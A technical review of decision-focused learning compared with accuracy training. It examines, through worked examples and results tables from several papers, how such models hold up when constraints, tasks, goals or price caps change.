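In a small constructed example, a clinic decides whether to treat each patient based on a test score z. The benefit of treatment is z² − 1, so the clinic should treat patients who score above 1. Scores in the training data are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The clinic can use only straight-line models to predict the benefit, so its model class is misspecified.

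Least squares gives the line 2z − 5/3, which crosses zero at 5/6. The clinic therefore treats patients with scores between 5/6 and 1 who would be better off without treatment, and its average regret is

½ ∫ (1 − z²) dz from 5/6 to 1 ≈ 0.013

Regret training can reach zero regret, for example with the line 0.5(z − 1), which crosses zero at z = 1, where the benefit does too. The setup could then change in one of two ways. The scores could move to the range from −2 to 0 while the benefit is still z² − 1, or the scores could stay as they were while each treatment now costs 1.

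| Situation | Best possible average benefit | Regret, least squares | Regret, decision-trained line |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.667 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Scores between −2 and 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Treatment cost of 1 | 0.276 | 0.005 | 0.276 |

When the scores shift, both lines are negative across the new range, so the clinic treats nobody and loses the entire benefit. Patients with scores below −1 should have been treated, but nothing in the training data showed that the curve rises again there. The accuracy-trained line is no more robust than the other, because it was the best fit only for scores between 0 and 2. On the new range, the best-fitting line would be −2z − 5/3.

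The same is true of prediction in general. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that, under covariate shift, a misspecified model fitted to the training inputs can be far from the best one for the new inputs. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) traces to Shimodaira (2000). It gives more weight to the training cases that are more common under the new conditions. It cannot help this clinic because the clinic's old and new scores do not overlap, so there are no relevant cases to weight.

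If the model class included a z² term, least squares would recover z² − 1 and have zero regret in all three situations. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of well-specified problems, maximum likelihood on the old data alone finds the best predictor for the new inputs. Shift still makes the task harder. For example, if the true relationship were a straight line plus noise, moving from scores between 0 and 2 to scores between −2 and 0 would multiply the fitted line's expected squared error by seven, though the error would still shrink toward zero with more data.

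A richer model class does not give this protection to a model trained on regret alone. The larger class still contains the line 0.5(z − 1), which has zero regret on the original scores, so training may still select it. Accuracy training has its clearest theoretical advantage under covariate shift in this case.

When the treatment cost rises to 1, the clinic should treat only patients who score above √2, or about 1.41, where the benefit exceeds 1. The training data contained enough information to find this threshold, and the least-squares line comes close, reaching 1 at a score of 4/3. The decision-trained line only had to get the sign of the benefit right in training. It never predicts a benefit above 0.5, so a clinic using it now treats no one. Its regret rises from 0 to 0.276, while that of least squares falls slightly.

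This result depends on which line training selects and on the direction of the cost change. Every line a(z − 1) with a positive slope a has zero regret in training, and a slope of 2 instead of 0.5 would have left a regret of only 0.005 after the cost was introduced, about the same as least squares. SPO+ would have ruled out the line with slope 0.5, because in this noise-free case the SPO+ loss is zero only for slopes of at least 1.5. For those slopes, regret under the new cost stays below 0.11. If the clinic received a payment of 1 for each treatment instead of paying 1, it should treat everyone. It would do so using the decision-trained line, while least squares would still turn away patients with scores below 1/3, for a regret of about 0.006.

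## What happens when the constraints change after training?

In theory, an accurate forecast of linear costs leads to good decisions over any feasible region, whereas training on regret can be expected to do so only for the region used in training. Lee and colleagues tested this by training models under one set of constraints and evaluating them under another, without retraining. They kept the process that generated the costs the same.

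Two of their three problems are the road grid and the knapsack described earlier. Each case has five features drawn from a normal distribution, and a fixed random pattern determines which features affect each road or item. If s is the sum of those features divided by √5, the true cost or value is

c = ((s + 3)/3.5)^degree + 1

where the degree is 2, 4, 6 or 8. Lee and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 cases with each of six methods, stopping after ten minutes or once regret on 500 validation cases no longer improved. They measured normalized regret on 500 test cases and averaged it over five random seeds. One of the six methods is their own, PEAR, which trains on the projected prediction error plus a small share of the part that the projection removes.

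### A new trip on the road grid

In training, every trip runs from the top left corner of the grid to the bottom right, on roads that lead only right or down. The test trip connects the other two corners, but the paper describes it inconsistently. In the main text, the origin and destination are swapped, while in the appendix, the vehicle travels from the top right to the bottom left on unchanged roads. The trip in the appendix is impossible if the roads lead only right or down, so the test presumably let vehicles use some roads in the other direction. The starting corner matters little, since a route and its reverse use the same streets.

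| Training method | Degree 2, training trip | Degree 2, new trip | Degree 8, training trip | Degree 8, new trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (MSE) | 0.14% | 0.14% | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| SPO+ | 0.12% | 9.38% | 4.4% | 43.4% |
| Perturbed Fenchel-Young | 0.18% | 9.38% | 5.2% | 32.3% |
| Black-box differentiation | 0.51% | 3.59% | 14.8% | 31.1% |
| LAVA | 0.10% | 16.84% | 6.2% | 123.4% |
| PEAR | 0.10% | 0.32% | 4.2% | 21.4% |

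The accuracy-trained model does about as well on the new trip as on the old one, while the other five get worse. At degree 8, SPO+ has 11 points less regret than the accuracy-trained model on the old trip but 29 points more on the new one. LAVA's routes cost more than twice as much as the best available. PEAR comes closest to the accuracy-trained model, with 7.1 per cent regret at degree 6 compared with 6.5 per cent.

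At degree 8, PEAR's regret rises by 17.2 points and black-box differentiation's by 16.2, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' statement that PEAR degrades the least of the decision-focused methods. PEAR still makes much better decisions after the change because its regret started far lower.

Misspecification cannot be the main cause of the failures, because they also occur at degree 2, where a linear model fits almost perfectly and accuracy training reduced the prediction error to 0.00. A model trained with SPO+ could have made the same predictions with about the same regret on the training trip, but it learned predictions that worked for that trip and gave a regret of 9.4 per cent on the new one.

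Lee and colleagues suggest that most decision-focused methods "memorize optimal paths" and do not learn costs that transfer. But on the training trip, the models chose good routes in test cases with features and costs they had never seen, which is hard to explain by literal memorization. A more specific explanation is that the models learned how the training routes compare, and the new trip depends on different comparisons.

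A single block of the grid shows how this can happen. Suppose its top, right, bottom and left sides have costs of 3, 5, 6 and 4. The training trip runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the vehicle takes either the top and right sides, for a total of 8, or the left and bottom sides, for a total of 10. This trip always uses the top and right sides together, so only their sum affects the choice. A model that predicts 7 and 1 for them, instead of 3 and 5, still gets the sum right and chooses the lower-cost route.

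The new trip crosses the block from top right to bottom left. The vehicle can now take the top and left sides, which cost 7, or the right and bottom sides, which cost 11. The model predicts 11 for the first pair and 7 for the second, so the vehicle takes the more expensive route.

The full grid has the same problem. The model predicts 40 costs, but 16 numbers, one per block, are enough to compare any two training routes. If each predicted cost stays with the same street in the test, those 16 numbers do not determine a single comparison between routes on the new trip. SPO+, the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss, black-box differentiation and LAVA all depend on the predictions only through comparisons between training routes, so none of them corrects an error like the one in the example. (This also means that on a road network, SPO+ cannot have its single minimum at the true average costs.)

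The roads on the new trip had a training signal, but an incomplete one. Every road lies on some training route, and every training case included that road's true cost. Squared error penalizes a mistake on each road separately, while the decision-focused losses miss mistakes that always cancel out. PEAR restores a little of the missing signal, which may be why it comes second. Testing PEAR without that addition would show how much it contributes.

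Prediction error on the original problem is a good indicator of which models will fail here. At degree 8, ranking the six models by prediction error gives almost the same order as ranking them by regret on the new trip. Only the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss and black-box differentiation swap places, and their prediction errors are nearly equal, at 5.64 and 5.65. Regret on the training trip does not predict these failures, since accuracy training has the highest.

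Checks of this kind predate these experiments. *Neural Weighted A\** (2021) presents a method for learning path costs from images of maps. It also tests the learned costs on trips from random new starting points, because the cost of crossing a piece of terrain should not depend on where the trip began.

### A smaller or larger knapsack

For the knapsack, Lee and colleagues trained with room for half the total weight of the items and then changed the capacity to 30, 70 or 90 per cent of it. This table gives normalized regret for all six methods at degree 4 and for three of them at degree 8:

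| Training method | Degree | Capacity 0.3 | Capacity 0.5 (training) | Capacity 0.7 | Capacity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (MSE) | 4 | 1.27% | 0.92% | 1.04% | 1.56% |
| SPO+ | 4 | 0.54% | 0.38% | 0.83% | 2.52% |
| Perturbed Fenchel-Young | 4 | 0.63% | 0.44% | 0.92% | 3.79% |
| Black-box differentiation | 4 | 1.00% | 0.91% | 1.91% | 5.54% |
| LAVA | 4 | 1.35% | 0.48% | 0.64% | 3.34% |
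| PEAR | 4 | 0.59% | 0.32% | 0.36% | 0.59% |
| Accuracy (MSE) | 8 | 4.25% | 2.29% | 2.04% | 2.73% |
| SPO+ | 8 | 1.98% | 0.76% | 1.19% | 3.07% |
| Perturbed Fenchel-Young | 8 | 2.66% | 1.06% | 1.26% | 3.31% |

At degree 8, SPO+ keeps its lead over accuracy training at capacities of 0.3 and 0.7 but loses it at 0.9. PEAR has lower regret than either at every capacity. (It is not the best in every setting, as the appendix claims: SPO+ is slightly ahead at capacity 0.3 for degrees 2 and 4.)

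When the capacity falls to 0.3, regret rises by more points under accuracy training (2.0, compared with 1.2 under SPO+) but by a larger factor under SPO+ (2.6, compared with 1.9). Both increases come partly from the denominator, which shrinks with the capacity. At a capacity of 0.9, the denominator is larger than in training, yet SPO+'s regret still quadruples, so the value lost more than quadruples.

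The damage is much smaller than on the road grid, partly because some errors that hardly affect decisions in training also hardly affect them at a new capacity. Suppose a model adds 3 to the predicted value of an item for every unit of its weight. This adds the same total to every full load, so it hardly affects which load looks best. Training at capacity 0.5 cannot detect the error, but the error does equally little harm at 0.3 or 0.9 because the items' weights stay the same. On the grid, the new trip changed which roads can follow one another, and errors that used to cancel no longer did.

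A new capacity does change which items are close calls. Item weights are whole numbers from 1 to 10, drawn at random, so 100 items include about ten of each weight. If all items had the same value, the best load would take the lightest first. The close calls would then be between items of weight 7 at the training capacity of 0.5, weight 6 at 0.3, and weight 10 at 0.9. A model trained at 0.5 leaves out nearly all the heaviest items, so it learns little about how they compare with each other. Actual values vary, which blurs these boundaries, but the pattern fits the modest loss at 0.3 and the large loss at 0.9.

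Lee and colleagues instead attribute the result at 0.3 to the importance of rankings in a knapsack problem. They think decision-focused methods capture these rankings and training for accuracy does not. That may explain why SPO+ leads at the training capacity, but it does not explain the reversal at 0.9, where the decision depends on rankings just as much.

Unfinished training may also contribute. SPO+ ran for the full ten minutes at every degree without meeting the stopping rule, so more time might have improved its results at all capacities.

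At degree 8, PEAR has the second-highest prediction error of the six but the lowest regret at every capacity, so prediction error does not indicate robustness here. Some of that error may be harmless, such as an added amount proportional to each item's weight or a common rescaling of all values.

### Portfolios that allow short selling

The third test uses real data from 2010 to 2024 on the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. The model forecasts returns over the next 21 trading days from the previous 63. The optimizer then balances expected return against risk. In training, it must invest the whole budget and cannot hold a negative amount of any stock. In the test, Lee and colleagues allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. They lowered the minimum fraction of the budget in any one stock from 0 to −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 or −1.

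They compared accuracy training with PEAR and with two software packages for differentiable optimization layers, QPTH and CvxpyLayers. Normalized regret was as follows:

| Training method | No short selling (training) | Bound −0.1 | Bound −0.3 | Bound −0.5 | Bound −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (MSE) | 90.8% | 119.9% | 126.4% | 130.6% | 138.3% |
| PEAR | 85.4% | 124.1% | 136.5% | 142.6% | 153.4% |
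| QPTH | 87.9% | 129.3% | 145.5% | 152.4% | 162.4% |
| CvxpyLayers | 87.4% | 129.8% | 149.0% | 156.9% | 167.6% |

Accuracy training has the highest regret under the original constraints and the lowest at every new bound, so it degrades the least. Its initial disadvantage is uncertain, because the regret of the three other methods varied by about 7 points between seeds. The gap after the change is clearer. At the loosest bound, accuracy training's regret is 15 points lower than PEAR's.

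All the figures are high because returns are hard to forecast. Regret above 100 per cent means that the penalty for risk outweighed the portfolio's return, so an investor would have been better off holding cash that earned nothing. None of these models works well for short selling, though training for accuracy gives the least bad results.

The former ban on short selling had hidden some of the prediction errors. Suppose two stocks return 6 and 2 per cent, and the investor subtracts a risk penalty of 2(x₁² + x₂²), where x₁ and x₂ are the shares of the budget in each stock. The best portfolio puts everything into the first stock and is worth 6 − 2 = 4. A model that predicts 6 and −2 leads to the same portfolio if the investor cannot sell short. With short selling allowed, the optimizer shorts the second stock for half the budget and puts 1.5 times the budget into the first, a portfolio whose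 true value is 9 − 1 − 5 = 3.

The example matches the bias that Lee, Bae and Jeon found in their decision-trained models, which underestimated the stocks they left out of the portfolio. Leaving out an underestimated stock costs nothing if it did not belong in the portfolio anyway, but if it is sold short, a larger error means a larger loss. Prediction error is therefore informative again in this problem, and ranking the four models by it gives the same order as their results under every new bound.

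### Forecasts clipped to a price cap

Hidden errors can also start to harm decisions when the constraints stay the same but someone alters the forecast before using it. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) studies a battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. *Perturbed Decision-Focused Learning for Modeling Strategic Energy Storage* (Yi, Alghumayjan and Xu, 2024) also notes that such trading depends more on the spread between prices than on their level. The battery must end each day with the charge it started with. If it loses no energy, it sells as much as it buys, so adding the same amount to every predicted price does not change which trades are best. In that case, decision-focused training does not penalize errors in the price level.

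In India's day-ahead electricity market, the regulator caps prices. A battery operator who knows the cap may cut any higher forecast down to it, which can only bring the forecast closer to the actual price. Mukherjee and Panda give a two-period example in which this eliminates the battery's profit. The actual prices are 5 and 10, the cap is 10, and a round of buying and selling costs 4. A forecast of 7 and 14 has a spread of 7, so the battery trades and earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. This forecast has an SPO+ loss of zero. Clipping changes it to 7 and 10, which lowers the mean squared error from 10 to 2. But the spread of 3 no longer covers the trading cost, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing.

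Real batteries lose some energy in each cycle, so the price level has a small effect on the decision and the model can gradually learn it during training. Learning was slow in the Indian data, where the market caps prices at 10,000 rupees per megawatt-hour. The average level was off by about 2,450 rupees after 150 training steps and by about 430 after 5,000.

Mukherjee and Panda tested five decision-focused variants on 1,158 days of Indian prices. A plain average of three statistical forecasts beat all of them, but only by about 0.7 per cent of the profit possible with perfect foresight. On 53 later days, when 62 per cent of prices were at the cap, no decision-focused variant beat the average forecast or a simple regression, but most of the differences from the average forecast were not statistically significant. These results are weak evidence that clipping reduces profit in practice, and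 stronger evidence that decision-focused training brought no gain in this market.

The problem is also avoidable. The cap limits actual prices, and the operator does not have to apply it to the optimizer's inputs. Mukherjee and Panda also propose taking the price level from a separate model, so that decision-focused training cannot shift it.

### When the model has to predict the constraints

In all the experiments so far, the decision maker knew the constraints when deciding. Sometimes the model has to predict them, for example when a firm loads a truck before it knows the exact weight of the goods. A wrong prediction can then lead to an infeasible decision, one that breaks the true constraints, even if nothing has changed since training.

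Training for accuracy works badly for predicted constraints because overestimates and underestimates have different consequences. If a model underestimates a truck's capacity, the firm leaves some goods behind, but if it overestimates the capacity, the load does not fit. A model with symmetrical errors overestimates about half the time, so an optimizer that fills all the predicted space will break the limit about half the time.

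Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, propose a method called Odece, which combines two losses:

Loss = α · (infeasibility loss) + (1 − α) · (optimality loss)

The infeasibility loss applies when the decision made from the prediction breaks a true constraint. It is lower the more clearly the predicted constraints would have ruled that decision out. Training on this loss alone could lead a model to predict a capacity so small that the firm loads nothing, which is always feasible but useless. The optimality loss counters this by penalizing predictions that rule out the best decision, but on its own it could lead to predicted constraints so loose that almost any decision seems allowed. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the decision maker wants to avoid infeasible decisions.

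Mandi and colleagues tested the method on three problems. Two involve a knapsack with 50 items and three separate capacity limits, where the model predicts either the weights or the capacities. In the third, a brass factory buys ore from ten suppliers without knowing its exact metal content, and must end up with enough copper and zinc. Each cell gives the share of infeasible decisions, followed by the average regret of the feasible ones:

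| Training method | Knapsack weights | Knapsack capacities | Brass production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (MSE) | 33.5%, 6.3% | 58.8%, 17.1% | 53.2%, 16.9% |
| Odece, α = 0.2 | 95.2%, 1.7% | 79.1%, 12.3% | 79.0%, 8.1% |
| Odece, α = 0.5 | 13.4%, 8.1% | 5.3%, 39.2% | 47.1%, 27.0% |
| Odece, α = 0.8 | 6.5%, 12.7% | 3.8%, 42.8% | 17.4%, 48.6% |

Raising α makes decisions feasible more often but increases regret. At α = 0.8, the share of infeasible knapsack loads drops from 33.5 to 6.5 per cent when the model predicts weights, while regret doubles. In all three problems, no value of α that Mandi and colleagues tried gave both fewer infeasible decisions and lower regret than accuracy training. The method does let the decision maker choose how to trade feasibility against regret, which plain accuracy training does not.

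Regret is a poor measure on its own here because it leaves out every infeasible decision. The 1.7 per cent regret for α = 0.2 covers only the feasible loads, which were fewer than one in twenty. CombOptNet, an earlier method in the same comparison, had an average regret of 0.0 per cent when it predicted weights, but 99.6 per cent of its loads were infeasible.

Other approaches have the same trade-off. *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) reports that a higher penalty for breaking constraints leads to fewer infeasible decisions but higher regret on the feasible ones. *PolyStepOR* (2026) makes decision-focused models easier to train because it needs neither gradients nor records of the best decisions, but the models' predictions can still lead to infeasible decisions.

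Training fixes how cautious this kind of decision-focused model is. If a firm becomes less willing to risk an overloaded truck, it has to retrain with a higher α. With an accuracy-trained model, it could plan for 10 per cent less capacity than the model predicts and change that margin daily. Mandi and colleagues compare Odece with accuracy training without any such margin, so it remains open how much of the reduction in infeasible decisions a margin alone would achieve, and how much regret it would add.

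## Can one predictor serve several decision problems?

A decision-focused predictor can serve several decision problems if its training covers the range of problems they come from. There is little evidence that it works outside that range. This matters because organizations reuse forecasts across decisions. A delivery firm, for example, needs one set of travel times for all its vans, although each van has different stops.

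An accurate forecast of linear costs works for all of these trips, but most of the decision-focused models in the road-grid experiment learned from a single trip and did badly on another. An obvious remedy is to train on several trips at once.

### Training on several problems at once

Tang and Khalil (2022), in *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize*, do this by adding up decision losses. Each problem, or task, has its own feasible region and its own loss, such as SPO+, and the model minimizes a weighted sum:

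Total loss = Σ uₜ · (decision loss on task t)

If all tasks use the same roads, the model makes one set of cost predictions and is trained on every task. If the costs differ between tasks, the tasks share the early layers of a neural network and each has its own final layers.

The simplest choice is to set every weight uₜ to 1, but a task with large gradients can then dominate training. GradNorm adjusts the weights during training to keep the tasks' gradients similar in size. Tang and Khalil also tried adding the mean squared error of the predicted costs to the loss.

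They tested these options on a network of 30 places. Some tasks involved finding the shortest path between two places, and others the shortest tour through a larger set of places. With 100 training cases, the model that combined SPO+, GradNorm and squared error had the lowest regret overall. The accuracy-trained model predicted costs more accurately but made much worse decisions. In a version trained on the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss, regret also fell as the number of tasks grew, especially for the tours.

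The benefit of joint training depends on data being scarce. With 1,000 training cases, it no longer beat training a separate model for each task. In a second experiment, on maps from the game Warcraft, separate models matched and sometimes beat joint training as the training set grew. A firm may still prefer a shared model, because separate ones can predict different travel times for the same road at the same hour.

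The "unseen test data" in these experiments are new cases of the tasks the model trained on. Tang and Khalil did not try the model on a new task, and success on the training tasks does not guarantee success there. Take the city block from the previous section, whose top, right, bottom and left sides cost 3, 5, 6 and 4. Suppose a model trains on both diagonal trips and predicts 3, 1.5, 6 and 0.5:

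| Trip | Route | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left to bottom right (training) | Top, right | 8 | 4.5 |
| | Left, bottom | 10 | 6.5 |
| Top right to bottom left (training) | Top, left | 7 | 3.5 |
| | Right, bottom | 11 | 7.5 |
| Bottom left to bottom right (new) | Bottom | 6 | 6 |
| | Left, top, right | 12 | 5 |

The model predicts the cost difference between the routes exactly on both training trips, but on the new trip it sends the van on a detour that costs twice as much as the direct road. Training on the trips along the bottom and left sides as well would give four comparisons, enough to determine all four costs. More tasks therefore help with transfer only if they add new comparisons between the costs. The squared-error term does not depend on the choice of tasks.

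### When the goal changes

The objective can change as well as the constraints. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, study this in medical treatment, where each decision affects the next. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (the patient's condition), actions (the treatments), transition probabilities (how the condition changes after each treatment) and a reward for each step. A planner uses these to find a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state.

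Here the model predicts the transitions, while doctors choose the reward. A model with the correct transition probabilities would work for any reward. But Sharma and colleagues want models simple enough for doctors to inspect, and such models usually cannot match the true transitions. The reward is a weighted mix of two goals, such as shrinking a tumour and limiting side effects:

Reward = w · R₁ + (1 − w) · R₂

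A model trained for decisions at one value of w can be badly wrong about anything that matters only at other values. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can move in two directions. Its steps are 1.5 units long in the first direction and 5 in the second, but the model can use only one step length for both. The training reward depends only on the first direction, so decision-focused training results in a step length close to 1.5. The second goal rewards moving up to 13 units in the second direction and heavily penalizes going further. With a step length of 1.5, the model would predict that the agent can safely take eight steps, but the third step would take it past 13 units.

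Their remedy, robust decision-focused learning (RDF), trains on a range of rewards. Let J(w) be the true return of the policy that the planner finds with the model's transitions when the weight is w. RDF solves

Maximize the average of J(w) over the expected range of w

Subject to J(w₀) ≥ δ

where w₀ is the original weight and δ is the lowest acceptable return on the original goal. RDF exploits the fact that many models do equally well at w₀, and selects one that also does well elsewhere. Doctors have to supply only the limits of the range, and the method then uses evenly spaced weights within it. The price is more computation, because the planner has to find a policy for every weight during training.

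In the two-direction example, the plain decision-focused model's performance dropped sharply as w moved away from its training value. The accuracy-trained model transferred better, and RDF transferred best while losing almost no performance on the original goal.

Sharma and colleagues also used a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours. They trained a linear model with a weight of 0.75 on tumour reduction and tested it with weights from 0.5 to 1. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, RDF reduced the tumour's diameter by about 35 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for plain decision-focused training. For patients who could tolerate more, both methods reduced it by about 50 per cent. Several plain models had similar returns on the original goal but widely different returns on the others, so good performance in training did not predict which models would transfer.

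RDF achieves this with an inaccurate transition model. Its root-mean-square error for drug concentration was 1.70, compared with 0.14 for accuracy training and 3.94 for plain decision-focused training. The RDF model overestimated the concentration late in treatment and when the level was already high. With a penalty on high concentrations, this bias makes the planner withhold doses, which suits patients who want fewer side effects. The accuracy-trained model did not have this bias, but its policies were poor.

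The third test used records of 5,939 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The training reward covered blood pressure and kidney function, and the test rewards gave weight to oxygen levels and consciousness. Plain decision-focused training again lost much of its performance. Accuracy training was steadier but performed poorly overall, and RDF did best. These results are estimates from past records, since nobody treated patients with the policies.

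The tests support training on a range of goals when that range is known in advance. In the chemotherapy experiment, the test weights came from the same range used to train RDF, so the experiment did not test how RDF performs when a hospital adopts a goal outside that range.

### What counts as an unseen task

Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Learning MDPs from Features*, conclude that decision-focused learning generalizes better to "unseen tasks" than accuracy training. Their unseen tasks are new examples of the same kind of problem, so this result does not contradict the failures described above. For example, a model that helps a ranger find poachers' snares learns from the features and patrol records of some parks, then predicts the risks in a new park from its features alone. The new park comes from the same distribution as the old ones, and the ranger's goal does not change.

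Wang and colleagues used seven MDPs for training, one for validation and two for testing, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Besides the snare problem, they simulated a grid with hidden cliffs and a health worker who helps tuberculosis patients take their medicine. The training records came from either random or near-optimal decisions. This table gives the estimated performance on the test MDPs, where higher is better. The two decision-focused versions differ in the optimality condition through which they compute gradients:

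| Problem | Past decisions | Accuracy-trained | Decision-focused, policy gradient | Decision-focused, Bellman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliffs | Random | −12.0 | −11.2 | −11.3 |
| Grid with cliffs | Near-optimal | 4.2 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Snares | Random | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Snares | Near-optimal | 3.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Tuberculosis | Random | 35.8 | 38.4 | 38.6 |
| Tuberculosis | Near-optimal | 38.7 | 40.8 | 41.1 |

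Decision-focused training leads in every row, although the gap in the first row is smaller than the reported margins of error. Two versions with a cruder gradient approximation did slightly worse than accuracy training on the snare problem. With random patrol records, the accuracy-trained model had a low prediction error and made good decisions on the training parks but did poorly on the test parks. Decision-focused training therefore seems to help a model generalize from a few examples, which is different from coping with a new goal or new constraints. The decision-focused models were also trained partly for accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 on the prediction loss.

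In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) also report lower regret than both accuracy training and earlier decision-focused methods on several tasks, again using only the features available at test time. They write the MDP as a linear program with the predicted rewards in the objective and the predicted transitions in the constraints, so the optimality of the conditional mean for linear costs does not settle which training method is better here.

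Sometimes only the options are new. Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, train digital twins, which are simulators of a real system that help people choose between policies. Their loss combines simulation error with a penalty for ranking policies in the wrong order:

Loss = (1 − λ) · (simulation loss) + λ · (ranking loss)

The correct ranking is usually unknown, so they estimate it from past data. In a simulated cancer-treatment problem, they trained on five treatment policies and tested on 11 others with the reward unchanged. The average regret from picking the policy that looked best was 49 with the combined loss and 96 with simulation loss alone, with standard errors of about 18. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.50 with the combined loss and 0.40 with simulation loss alone. That gap was much wider on the five training policies, at 0.64 against 0.10, so only part of the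 improvement in ranking carried over to the new policies.

### Mixing accuracy with decision quality

Several of these methods add a prediction loss to the decision loss. The usual way is a weighted sum:

Loss = (1 − β) · (prediction loss) + β · (decision loss)

Besides discouraging errors that do not affect the training decisions, this can give the model a useful gradient where the decision loss is flat.

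However, the weight β can misrepresent how much each loss influences training. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) found in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* that the gradient of the prediction loss was typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as that of the decision loss, and that the two often pointed in conflicting directions. Suppose the prediction and decision gradients are (100, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). With equal weights, their sum is (99.4, 0.8), and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the prediction loss but raises the decision loss.

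Jeon and colleagues instead scale both gradients to length 1 before adding them. If u_pred and u_dec are the results, the model follows the direction

α · u_pred + u_dec

In the example, with α = 1, this vector is (0.4, 0.8), and a small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. The length of the step depends on the geometric mean of the two original lengths, which is 10 here.

One version of the method keeps α at 1 throughout. The other starts there and moves towards the decision loss as training goes on, with

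α = 1 / (1 + e^(t − 50))

where t counts passes through the training data. The change is fairly abrupt: α is almost 1 for most of the first 50 passes, 0.5 at the 50th and below 0.01 by the 55th. Both versions therefore begin with an equal blend of accuracy and decision quality.

Jeon and colleagues compared the methods on knapsacks, on the choice of websites for advertisements, and on portfolios. They divided regret by that of a very bad decision, such as leaving the knapsack empty, so 0 is the best possible result. The "best fixed mixture" column gives the lowest regret among five values of β:

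| Problem | Accuracy only | Decisions only | Best fixed mixture | Equal blend | Shifting blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, equal weights | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.068 |
| Knapsack, varied weights | 0.360 | 0.330 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.204 |
| Advertising | 0.425 | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Advertising, with 500 irrelevant targets | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
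| Portfolio | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.509 | 0.504 | 0.504 |

Blending the two losses beat using either one alone in all five settings, though the margin for portfolios was about the size of the reported error. Shifting the blend's weight towards the decision loss made almost no difference. The equal blend is more likely to do well on a new problem because it still penalizes errors that don't affect the training decisions.

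Jeon and colleagues report results only for the problems on which the models trained, so whether one predictor can serve other decision problems remains untested. Sharma and colleagues doubt that mixing works when the goal changes a lot. They write that an earlier method, which maximized accuracy while requiring a high return on one reward, fails on very different rewards, but they did not include it in their experiments.

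### Guarantees for a whole class of goals

No imperfect model can serve every goal. Suppose a treatment has a 60 per cent chance of success, but a model predicts 40 per cent. If success is worth 1 and an alternative is certain to yield 0.5, the model recommends the alternative even though the treatment is better. Amad and van der Schaar use this argument to prove that a simulator trained for accuracy will rank some policies wrongly for some reward if it cannot match the real system. Their proof requires only one wrong transition probability, so it also applies to simulators trained for decisions.

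A guarantee therefore has to limit the goals it covers or promise less than the best possible decisions. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, do both. An omnipredictor is a predictor f that works for every loss ℓ in a chosen class, in comparison with a chosen class of decision rules h. For each loss, there must be a simple function k that turns the forecast into an action such that

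E[ℓ(y, k(f(z)))] ≤ min over rules h of E[ℓ(y, h(z))] + ε

Here z stands for the features, y for the outcome and ε for a small error. Training does not require knowing the loss, and adapting to a new loss requires no further data.

For yes-or-no outcomes, k essentially picks the best action as if the forecast were the true probability. Suppose a hospital predicts whether each patient will need a bed. If a reserved bed costs 1 and a missing bed costs 20, the hospital should reserve a bed whenever the forecast exceeds 5 per cent. If the cost of a missing bed falls to 5, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, and the hospital can keep the same model.

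Treating forecasts as probabilities is safe only if they are reliable in the right way. Forecasts are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 30 per cent of patients with a forecast of 30 per cent need a bed. Multicalibration also requires this within many groups, such as older patients or those who arrive at night. Gopalan and colleagues use a version in which the actions of any competing rule must be almost uncorrelated with the outcomes among patients with the same forecast.

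This guarantees good decisions when the loss is convex in the action. For example, a competing rule might choose different actions for patients who all have a forecast of 30 per cent. Because its actions do not correlate with the outcomes, its average action is about the same for patients who need a bed and for those who do not. With a convex loss, if everyone received that average action instead, the average loss would be no higher, up to a small error. The best single action for a forecast of 30 per cent does at least as well.

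Gopalan and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that meet a mild smoothness condition. An algorithm can build such a predictor efficiently if it can find a rule slightly better than guessing whenever a fairly good rule exists.

The guarantee has limits. It is relative to the chosen rules and sparse linear combinations of them, so if all of those are poor, the decisions may be poor too. The predictor generally has to be more complex than the rules, which is a drawback for doctors who want a model they can read. Multicalibration is also not enough for non-convex losses, such as those that arise when opening a ward has a fixed cost regardless of how many beds it holds.

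Constraints add a further difficulty because the function k turns each forecast into an action separately. If 14 patients have forecasts above 5 per cent but the hospital has only ten beds, the right action for one patient depends on the other 13. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to constraints unknown during training, provided that the groups of people that define them are known. For example, a hospital could later require equal access for two districts if the training had accounted for those districts. A new trip on a road network is a different kind of change because it alters which roads a single decision can combine.

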